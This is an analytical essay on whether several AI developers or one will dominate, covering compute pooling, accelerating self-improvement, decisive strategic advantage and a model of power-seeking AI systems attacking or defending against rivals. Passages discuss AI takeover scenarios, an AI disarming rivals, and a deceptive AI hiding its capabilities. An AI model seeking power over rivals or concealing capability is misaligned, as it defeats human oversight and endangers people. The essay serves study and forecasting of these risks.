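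Neither story is evidence that AIs would merge, and the second does not independently support the first. The second story's main writer says they took Consensus-1 from AI 2027 after other endings ran into problems, and does not know whether the similarity reflects something real or a lack of imagination.

### What would pooling projects add?

Today's AI systems don't own the data centres they run on, so the companies and governments behind them would make any decision to merge. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that these developers are better placed than later AI systems to prevent damaging conflict, by making their systems compatible or by building only one.

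Suppose three equal projects combine their chips in one training run, giving it three times the compute that any of them had alone. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, one project would triple its compute without any partners in

12 × ln 3 / ln 5 ≈ 8.2 months

The gain from pooling compute comes only once. If three projects each have one unit of compute in January, pooling immediately gives them three, which a separate project would not reach until September. A year later, the joint project has 15 units and a separate one has five. The joint project is still about eight months ahead, unless its extra compute has also sped up its research. To triple its compute by merging again, it would need six more partners of the original size.

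Eight months of growth in compute alone produces less than eight months of overall progress, because algorithms improve too. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, tripling it is equivalent to 5.7 months of progress. On Epoch AI's capability index, that would be between six and seven points, slightly more than Claude Fable 5.2's record gain but much less than the jump that came with reasoning models.

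Real projects have unequal amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. The total is 2.6 times OpenAI's amount and 3.8 times Anthropic's, so pooling would have given OpenAI the equivalent of about seven months of compute growth and Anthropic about ten. The figures are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, but whichever project is largest would gain the least compute from a merger and so have the least reason to agree to one.

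The benefit of merging could be larger than these sums suggest. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served its users, and much of the rest went on experiments. Three separate companies probably run many of the same experiments, and a joint project would need to run each only once. It would also have all three companies' trade secrets.

Companies can get more compute without merging, though. Most AI chips are outside the top laboratories, according to Epoch AI, so a laboratory with enough money can rent them. SpaceX already rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI models. As the top laboratories use more of the world's chips, growth in their compute may slow, and pooling would then save more time. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of chips sold each quarter does now, tripling it by pooling would save 14 months.

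### Should there be one project?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), from the research group Forethought, examines a merger of all Western efforts. Western companies would no longer have to race one another. Pooled compute might lengthen the American lead over China, giving the project time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. A single project could also spend more on protecting its models from theft.

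The same merger might also provoke China to centralise its own projects, blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, or try harder to steal the model. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the work. For example, if the joint project's compute grew only threefold a year, an outside rival that started with a third as much compute and increased it fivefold a year would catch up in just over two years. A modest loss of speed would therefore take years to cancel the merger's initial gain, but that gain could disappear sooner if the merger made researchers much less inventive.

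Forethought's main objection to centralising AI development in one project is that a small group could use the project's best systems to seize power. Few outsiders would have the expertise to notice misconduct, and the project would have less reason to sell those systems to anyone else. Forethought concludes, very tentatively, that centralising would probably do more harm than good.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a plan to limit that danger by sharing control among countries. *An international project to develop AGI* models the plan on Intelsat, the body that a group of countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions, but major ones would need two-thirds. Members would ban all other frontier training runs, and each founding member would have access to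 switches that could shut down the project's data centres.

The plan would pay for much larger training runs, but its main purpose is to give one developer a temporary monopoly so that it can slow down. Its author still tentatively favours the idea but has become more doubtful, partly because AI research may accelerate less than expected and ordinary commercial pressure may be enough to make AI systems safe.

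### Are developers moving towards a merger?

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation (Yildirim, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, 2026). The three companies are also exploring a body to set industry standards, similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). In November OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories agree to limit how far AI may surpass people (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

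None of these steps pools chips, models or staff. An agreed limit would tend to keep the leading companies at a similar level, which favours several systems emerging at once over a merger. According to 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly named a merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in conversation as one possible outcome of the race. The report is weak evidence that the companies plan to merge. Companies that worry about competition law when they cooperate on safety would face a much greater legal obstacle to a full merger.

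The clearest case of a merger took place inside one company, when Google combined its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. The combined laboratory did not pull ahead of its competitors, and the much smaller Anthropic matched GPT-4 before Google did. Nobody knows how the two laboratories would have done separately. Elsewhere, projects have split at least as readily as they have merged, as when staff left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

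A government could also force a merger. In AI 2027, American officials draw up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to give the leading company its rivals' data centres. This would raise the company's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 per cent, equal to about seven months of growth at today's rate. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, the president uses the same law to transfer most of one company's compute to another after China takes the lead. Fear of a foreign rival could therefore lead to a merger that the companies would not have chosen and that competition law would normally discourage.

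## Would rivals that start level stay level once AI speeds up AI research?

If the leading companies don't merge, they may well enter AI-driven research as close together as they are today, with weeks or a few months between them. That lag could continue to matter little, or it could become an enormous difference in what their AI systems can do. The result depends on how much each advance speeds up the next and how soon each company learns what its rivals have found.

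### How a fixed lag becomes a changing gap

Suppose a follower does everything the leader did, exactly three months later. The lag is always three months. The gap, meaning the leader's ability divided by the follower's, depends on how much the leader improved in those months. If ability doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months gives a gap of

2^(*L*/*d*)

A leader three months ahead is 1.19 times as capable as the follower if ability doubles every year, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month. In both cases the ratio stays constant, because ability rises by the same percentage every month.

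The gap widens when each doubling takes less time than the one before. A simple formula for such growth is

*A* = 1/(*T* − *t*)

where *A* is ability, *t* is the current date and *T* is a fixed date in the future. Twelve months before *T*, the next doubling takes six months, the one after it three months, and the one after that six weeks. The formula reaches infinity at *T*, which nothing real can do, so growth must depart from it at some earlier date. Until then, the gap is 1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*).

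| Growth | When | Gap from a three-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | Any time | 1.19 |
| Doubling every month | Any time | 8 |
| 1/(*T* − *t*) | 12 months before *T* | 1.25 |
| 1/(*T* − *t*) | 3 months before *T* | 2 |
| 1/(*T* − *t*) | 1 month before *T* | 4 |

Under this formula, a lag starts to matter when it is about as long as the time remaining. OpenAI took about a week to match Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. A year before *T*, a one-week lag would put a follower 2 per cent behind, and the leader would become twice as capable as the follower only in the last week. In *AI 2027*, rivals are three to nine months behind the fictional leader. If ability doubled every month, those lags would make the leader between 8 and 512 times as capable as its rivals.

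In these calculations, both projects follow the same path at the same speed, but one starts later. The leader doesn't have to sabotage anyone or make a discovery that its rivals can't.

### What makes growth speed up

Growth is exponential when whatever drives it increases by a steady percentage. If investors double their spending on AI every year, and each doubling raises AI's ability by the same percentage, ability will grow by that percentage every year, however capable AI has become. Growth is faster than exponential when progress raises the rate of further progress.

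Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes a loop of this kind in economic history. More ideas led to more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth rates rose over thousands of years. The loop broke after about 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. AI could restore it, because a company can spend extra income on chips to run more AI researchers, without waiting twenty years for people to grow up.

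The number of AI systems doing research could rise very quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends would let developers run about 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers each year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. If AI did one hundredth as much research as people do today, it would do a quarter as much after one year and more than six times as much after two.

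More researchers won't accelerate progress if research gets harder just as fast. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, measure this by counting how many times output doubles when the research input doubles. Progress accelerates if the number is above one, because each improvement adds more than enough research effort to produce the next, and slows after an initial burst if the number is below one. For AI software they estimate 1.2, but their range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both outcomes. They put the chance of acceleration from software alone at about 50 per cent.

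An estimate of 1.2 implies a fairly gentle acceleration. Suppose that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research a month. Each doubling of software efficiency then needs 2^(1/1.2) = 1.78 times as much research as the one before, so it takes 1.78/2 = 0.89 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, a developer with a three-month lead has software about 1.4 times as efficient as its follower's at the start, 1.9 times after 27 months and 3.3 times after 41 months. With an estimate of 3.6, the top of the range, the ratio would reach about 2.5 within a year. With an estimate of 0.4, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last, and the follower would soon be almost level. The formula 1/(*T* − *t*) describes an extreme case in which research never gets harder.

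A one-off speed-up has a more limited effect, because the gap between rivals would widen and then stop growing. If AI made research five times as fast and the pace then stayed there, a three-month lag would equal fifteen months of progress at the old rate.

### Software, chips and factories

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops, which differ in speed and in who would benefit:

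- AI can write better AI software. The main delay is the time needed to train a new leading model, about three months.
- AI can design better chips. Factories then have to adopt the new technology and make enough chips to matter, which takes many months.
- Robots can build more chip factories. A new factory takes years.

A company could run the software loop almost entirely on its own computers, so this loop offers the best chance of a lead that rivals don't see or share. If a follower were three months behind and a training run took three months, the follower would be one generation of models behind. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States.

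If progress depends on better chips as well as software, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share the gains. They sell to several AI developers, so a better chip would help the leader's rivals too. If progress also depends on new factories, power would spread further, perhaps to China and the Gulf states, which have strong industrial bases and more permissive regulation. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent with software and chip design combined, and 90 per cent with factories as well. These figures leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. An intelligence explosion that involves chips and factories is therefore more likely to accelerate than one based on software alone, but it would also start more slowly and be harder for one company to keep to itself.

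None of the loops could run forever. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software improvements could multiply effective compute about ten trillion times before reaching physical limits, which they equate to four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The leader would have to stop at those limits while the follower kept improving. A follower three months behind would therefore catch up three months after the leader reached them, provided the leader had not used the interval to shut it out.

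### Three projects or one?

So far the leader and follower have had equal resources. A project with more compute can do more research, but usually not in proportion. Two teams may run the same experiment, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished. Economists often write this as

research speed ∝ *C*^λ

where *C* is compute and λ (lambda) is a number below 1 when extra compute brings diminishing returns. With λ = 0.5, which is an illustration rather than a measurement, four times the compute gives twice the speed, and three times the compute gives 1.73 times the speed.

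Diminishing returns on compute make it harder for a leader to pull away. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had nearly one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. If research speed rises with the square root of compute (λ = 0.5) and everything else is equal, OpenAI's research would go only 21 per cent faster, and Anthropic would need fourteen and a half months to cover what OpenAI covered in twelve. Anthropic has not fallen behind nearly that fast, so other differences between the companies must matter at least as much as compute.

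They also weaken the feedback loop. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up research by only 41 per cent. Each doubling of ability then comes faster than the last only if it takes less than 41 per cent more research.

A small model shows how the number of projects affects progress. Three projects have one unit of compute each, and one unit produces one useful finding a month. A single project with all three units would produce √3, or about 1.73, different findings a month. If the work of separate projects overlaps as much as the work of teams inside one project, the three projects also produce 1.73 different findings a month between them, but each has only its own. The table gives the number of findings a project can use in four cases.

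| Case | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project with all the compute | 10.4 | 20.8 | 41.6 |
| Three that share nothing | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Three that share findings after six months | 6 | 16.4 | 37.2 |
| Three that share nothing, then merge at month 12 | 6 | 12, then 20.8 | 41.6 |

Sharing raises each project's rate of progress without a sudden jump in its total findings. For six months each project has only its own work. Then its rivals' old findings start to arrive, and its rate rises from 1 to 1.73 findings a month, matching the single project's. From then on it stays 4.4 findings behind the single project, or about two and a half months at the new rate.

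The merger immediately gives each project more usable findings and also speeds up later progress. When the three projects open their files to one another, each goes from 12 usable findings to 20.8. By AI Impacts' measure, that is a discontinuity of almost nine months. This doesn't include the one-off gain from putting all their chips into one training run. If the projects had already been sharing findings with a six-month delay, the merger would have added only 4.4 findings and left the rate of progress unchanged.

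The size of the jump depends on how much the projects' findings differ. If all three had made the same 12 discoveries, a merger would bring no jump, and only the rate would rise. Separate projects can't divide the work as teams in one organisation can, so their findings probably overlap more than the model assumes. The leading AI companies also use similar methods and hire one another's staff, which should make the jump smaller still.

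The comparison can also favour separate projects. Large organisations waste effort on meetings, approvals, internal politics and duplicated experiments. If this waste were the whole reason for the diminishing returns, three small projects that shared everything immediately could produce up to 3 findings a month, while the large one would still produce 1.73.

Secrecy hurts followers more when research is faster. If every project worked ten times as fast and the delay stayed at six months, the shortfall from waiting would rise from 4.4 findings to 44. A merger at that point would add 44 findings at once, still only 4.4 months of one project's progress at the new speed.

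### Would a takeoff be local or widespread?

Hanson expected innovations to leak, as they did in earlier economic transitions. In the model above, the delay before sharing would then be short compared with the time it takes ability to double. All the main competitors would take off together, with the leader modestly ahead at most.

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* objected that leaks, spying and the spread of technology happen at the ordinary human pace. If one country were making progress at 100 times the normal speed, then by the time a secret leaked six months later, that country would have made the equivalent of another 50 years of progress.

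The objection is serious, but it leaves out the followers' own AI. A rival's AI could read a leaked design and test it within days, and a stolen copy of a model would contain the results of all the research that went into it. But theft and distillation would still require access, and the leader could keep its newest system to itself.

Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff rests on feedback within one project. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts his argument about computer chips. Engineers once doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every 18 months, a pace that depended on how fast they thought. If minds a million times as fast did the same work with no other delays, a doubling would take about 47 seconds. There would be other delays, such as building and testing the chips, and these largely determine how far a leader could get before a rival arrived.

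Yudkowsky also argues that steady growth can have sudden effects. In one illustration of his view, an AI's effective IQ starts near zero and triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper, but when it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. A follower three months behind always has about three-quarters of the leader's score, 11 when the leader has 15 and 152 when the leader has 200, but only the later difference could decide who controls an economy. He adds that a deceptive AI might hide how capable it had become, and rivals could not respond to a lead they hadn't noticed.

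The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the opposite case in a debate with Yudkowsky in late 2021. He argued that whatever a company can build this year, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse version of it last year, and that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is excellent at it. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within one year, though he saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

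One project could still get far ahead even if Christiano's prediction is right, though the prediction is often taken as reassurance against this. If output followed 1/(*T* − *t*), it would double in four years, then in two, then in one, as Christiano expects. Yet a month before *T*, a project three months behind the leader would have only a quarter of the leader's output. Continuous progress makes it likely that close rivals exist when rapid growth begins, since there will be many slightly worse systems around, but it does not keep them close afterwards.

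Some researchers expect the decisive method to be one that nobody has discovered yet. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that large language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which the human brain shows to be possible. The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and the same design, without further changes, has allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes thinks that once somebody gets a brain-like method to do anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research, whereas AI 2027 assumes millions. He expects this step to take at most about two years of calendar time, and perhaps none if a single training run goes past both the first impressive results and superintelligence.

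His account therefore doesn't require recursive self-improvement. The takeoff would be sharp because little work remained, not because AI kept speeding up the work. The gap between rivals would depend on whether the takeoff was shorter than the leader's head start. If the takeoff took two months and the nearest rival was three months behind, the leader would finish before the rival began.

Byrnes also expects the new method to need very little compute, perhaps one gaming graphics card to train an AI with human ability. Until the method became known, a small group could use it without a data centre that anyone would notice. After that, tens of thousands of groups could copy it, and today's leaders would lose the advantage their chips give them. He notes that the researchers closest to such a method publish their work openly, which makes it more likely that several groups would be close behind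 the first to succeed.

Christiano answers that somebody would already have found such a profitable method. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but gives a few examples, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that had stayed open despite a million-dollar prize and might, for all anyone knew, have had a simple proof. In November 2026 researchers proved it with the help of AI. This shows that a long-standing problem can be solved suddenly, but the use of AI counts against another of Byrnes's predictions, that language models will never be more than routine research tools.

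Forethought, where Davidson and colleagues work, applies the arithmetic of lags to whole economies in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. If growth keeps accelerating, the country that starts ahead moves further ahead and could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output. Forethought's position is between Yudkowsky's and Hanson's. It thinks feedback could give the leading country in AI a lead this large, but only if that country tried hard to protect it, because technology would otherwise spread.

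### What AI is doing for AI research now

All these arguments depend on how much AI speeds up research at the company that owns it. Several companies have begun to publish figures, and the figures differ.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of the complex coding tasks involved in running models for users.

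A success rate doesn't measure how much agents speed up research. Even if agents did 46 per cent of all OpenAI's research instantly, the remaining 54 per cent would take as long as before, so research would be at most about 1.9 times as fast (1/0.54). The real gain should be smaller, because people choose which tasks to hand over and have to check the results. The speed of research will increasingly depend on the work that agents do badly, so a rival whose agents were better at that work could move ahead even with a lower average score.

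The agents are also expensive. Some researchers use $23,000 worth of AI a day, according to Udinmwen, while OpenAI reports a median of $2,400 at list prices. If research speed comes to depend on how much AI a company can afford to run, richer companies will gain an advantage that rivals can't get by reading published papers.

The clearest sign of acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen staff and examining data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent range from 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's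 own version of Epoch AI's index.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. The 1.9 estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considers two explanations for this difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

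If Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old pace for a year while a rival that started level stayed at the old pace, Anthropic would end the year almost eleven months of ordinary progress ahead, or about 13 points on Epoch's public index. Yet OpenAI has kept roughly level. Either OpenAI has sped up too, or the acceleration inside Anthropic doesn't yet show in the models it sells. If both have sped up, a lag of the same length would leave a larger gap. At double the old pace, being three months behind would mean a gap of seven points on the index instead of three and a half.

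Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, telling METR that it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make METR's conclusion hard to check. They also bear directly on Hanson's argument, because Anthropic evidently believes that it knows things that would help its rivals and is trying to delay their finding out.

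Future gaps between rivals depend more on whether the speed-up continues than on its present size. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this to mean that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But a doubling of speed could be either a one-off gain or part of growth that keeps accelerating, and METR would need to see the speed-up itself grow over several generations of models to tell which. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

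Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. If Anthropic had doubled its pace while Google had gained nothing, the two would not stay level for long. But if a company can still beat the trend by spending more, money can make up for a smaller speed-up from AI.

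The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI helps with many tasks but hasn't yet raised the overall rate of progress. The release schedule is weak evidence either way, because a company can release models more often by making each one a smaller improvement. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to support his remark, so the October report remains the better evidence about Google.

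Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that work inside companies is much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. He compares estimates of how long a task, measured by the time a person would need, AI can complete 80% of the time. An extrapolation from benchmarks gives almost 27 hours for September 2026, while Naam's estimates from internal company data come to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 and similar forecasts predicted.

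His comparison is a good reason not to treat benchmark trends as forecasts of automated research. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which has not published comparable data. And a developer doesn't need AI that is right 80 per cent of the time if failures are easy to detect. The developer can run ten attempts at a faster training method and keep the one that works. Research that is easy to check should therefore speed up first, and a company will gain most if it can turn more of its work into such tasks.

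Forecasters also disagree about how soon strong feedback will begin. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. If full automation came then, trailing companies would have more than a decade to hire staff, buy chips and copy methods, and a lag of a few months would probably matter little. If the explosion came before 2029, companies would enter it with roughly the lags they have now.

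## When could the first system shut out the others?

A developer only weeks ahead could still end up with the only advanced AI system if it used those weeks to stop its rivals. A lead large enough to do this is called a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the idea well known, defines it as enough technological and other advantages to dominate the world completely. A project could have such an advantage and never use it, but if it did, the result might be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level. That agency could be an AI, a dictatorship or a democratic world government.

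### Long leads and short takeoffs

Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with the lag between the leading project and the next. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and one may never get far ahead of the others. If the length is somewhere in between, either could happen.

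To estimate the usual lag, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The second country was about 49 months behind with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb and 60 with missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. It was about four months behind with satellites and with intercontinental missiles, and one month behind with human spaceflight. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, puts the typical lag at a few months to a few years. Today's leading AI developers are often closer together than that, so on this comparison alone, only a very fast takeoff would leave one of them without rivals.

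But two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still be far apart in capability when the first one finishes. In Bostrom's example, a takeoff lasts twelve months and the leader starts six months early. An AI takes nine months to go from human level to the "crossover", where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more to reach superintelligence. When the leader finishes, the follower is only halfway through and still three months short of the crossover.

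A leader can lose its advantage if rivals copy its ideas, or if a government taxes it, seizes it or breaks it up. Bostrom thinks these pressures could weaken once the lead is large, because a follower that is too far behind may not be able to use the leader's discoveries. An AI might also keep secrets better than a company does, because its parts, unlike employees, don't resign or take bribes. People have sometimes kept important discoveries secret too. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key encryption by the early 1970s, several years before academics discovered them independently.

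### Why a leader might hold back

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter, describes two ways the country could have used this monopoly. It could have threatened or carried out a first strike on the Soviet Union, which the mathematician John von Neumann advocated and the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported. It could also have offered to give up the monopoly in return for international control of nuclear weapons. The United States tried a version of this with the Baruch Plan in 1946, but Stalin rejected it because he expected other countries to outvote the Soviet Union.

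Bostrom thinks an AI might be less cautious than human leaders. People and governments rarely stake everything on an even chance of doubling it, because they value what they could gain less than what they could lose. An AI whose goals had no such diminishing returns might take much worse risks. Human leaders also worry that their own side will split, and that an attack would cost money, kill people and anger the public. A single AI would have less reason to worry about a split, though teams of copies don't always behave like one agent. It might also find a way to disarm its rivals without killing anyone.

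The Americans may not even have had a decisive advantage. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few more cities might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe.

### Could one project outweigh the rest of the world?

Many people doubt that any single project could gain such a position. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* makes the same objection as Hanson, that one project is unlikely to out-innovate everyone else combined, and adds that weaker powers can form a coalition against the strongest.

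Christiano made the objection more precise in a contribution to KatjaGrace's post. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, he noted, it would account for only a modest fraction of world output. He also thought that a small group would normally sell or lease its technology, because technology is worth more when more people use it.

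The larger a project's budget, the smaller the rise in productivity it would need. A 10,000-fold rise would make a billion-dollar team as productive as $10 trillion of ordinary spending. A project that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold rise to reach the same level.

A leader may also not need to outproduce the world. One commenter suggested that it could be enough to overcome the armed forces able to stop it, or to steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano replied that theft works only for those who are better at it than everyone else, and that a rich AI company is more likely to have its own property confiscated. He was more concerned about a sudden change in what is valuable. If AI research abruptly became the most important resource, a company's share of the world's resources might rise from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent. He thought this unlikely, partly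 because others would probably see it coming.

Other commenters discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. The Spanish also had large numbers of local allies, and the diseases they carried killed many of their opponents. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, thought the allies made the comparison more relevant, because an AI could back one side in a human conflict and be in charge by the end of it.

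### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the problem as one of timing. Their model has two AI systems that seek power, and four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time, *T*, runs from the moment a system exists until it is acting freely and is able to plan an attack or a defence. This is a narrower meaning of "takeoff" than usual, because the system may not be superintelligent by the end.
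- Lag time, *L*, is the delay between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- Attack time, *A*, is how long a system needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time, *D*, is how long a system needs after its takeoff to complete a defence.

An attack permanently disables a system unless that system has finished its defence. In the simplest version, the leader always attacks and the follower always defends, each as soon as it can.

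Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes at *T* + *A*. The follower starts *L* later and goes through a takeoff of the same length, so its defence is ready at *L* + *T* + *D*. One system prevails if

*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*

Takeoff time is on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

*A* < *L* + *D*

Suppose the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3. The leader strikes 6 days after its takeoff ends, but the follower would not be ready until day 63, so only the leader survives. If the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence still takes 3, the follower is ready on day 18, before the attack, and both survive. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat these figures as averages with some uncertainty around each, the chance that one system prevails is almost 100 per cent in the first case and about 0.3 per cent in the second.

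The rule favours the attacker. The leader wins if attacking is quicker than defending, even with no lag. It also wins if the lag alone is longer than the attack takes, however good the follower's defence would have been.

Based on cybersecurity research, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be quick. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have time to find one at random. The defender repairs the one it finds, but there is a 99 per cent chance that the attacker has found a different one and can still get in. A defender that puts in more effort can change the balance. If it repairs 95 of the flaws, an attacker that finds only one has a 5 per cent chance of getting in.

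Developers could therefore help followers survive by fixing their systems' weaknesses before takeoff. Limiting the systems' access to resources could also help, because it slows attacks and defences without changing the lag. If an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the follower starts 51 days behind, its defence is ready on day 101, one day too late. If scarce resources make both actions take 50% longer, the defence is ready on day 126, before the attack finishes on day 150.

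Rivals may be much harder to disable if nuclear-armed governments back them. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The podcast interviewer Luisa Rodriguez reports that two of her guests think even AI would struggle to make a disarming strike nearly certain to work, because nobody can test one on the real target. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of 1,000 warheads would leave 50. In the model, a follower protected by nuclear weapons has part of its defence in place before its takeoff begins. That protection is incomplete, since a government might not start a nuclear war over the sabotage of a data centre.

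### What if the systems can choose?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next consider whether an attack is worth the risk to the leader. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 40. It should attack if its chance of success is above one-third. If retaliation or lost trade reduced the value of a failed attack to zero, the chance would have to be above 60 per cent. If a failed attack left it no worse off than peace, any chance of success would be enough.

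Letting either system attack or defend changes little. The follower's attack can beat a leader that is preparing a defence only if *L* + *A* is less than *D*, and the leader might attack while the follower prepares.

Uncertainty about who is ahead makes both systems more likely to defend, because a system that might be second has less chance of winning and more need of a defence. Additional rivals also make defence more likely, because a leader seeking sole control has to defeat all of them. If an attack on each of four rivals had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of defeating all four would be 66 per cent. Several rivals would give less protection if they had the same weaknesses, since an attack that worked on one would probably work on the others. The similarity of today's leading models weakens this protection.

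The model still assumes that the systems will not bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that a leader could accept concessions and attack later anyway. They accept that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word, which would make several systems more likely to survive.

### Does the length of takeoff matter?

Bostrom argues that the length and shape of a takeoff largely determine whether one project pulls far ahead of the rest. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, neither has any effect. Bostrom's example of a twelve-month takeoff has a lag of six months, so under the model the leader prevails if its attack takes less than six months plus the follower's defence time. The model gives the same answer for a ten-year takeoff with the same lag.

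Takeoff time cancels only because both systems need the same amount of it. If the leader needs *T*₁ and the follower *T*₂, the condition becomes

*A* < *L* + *D* + (*T*₂ − *T*₁)

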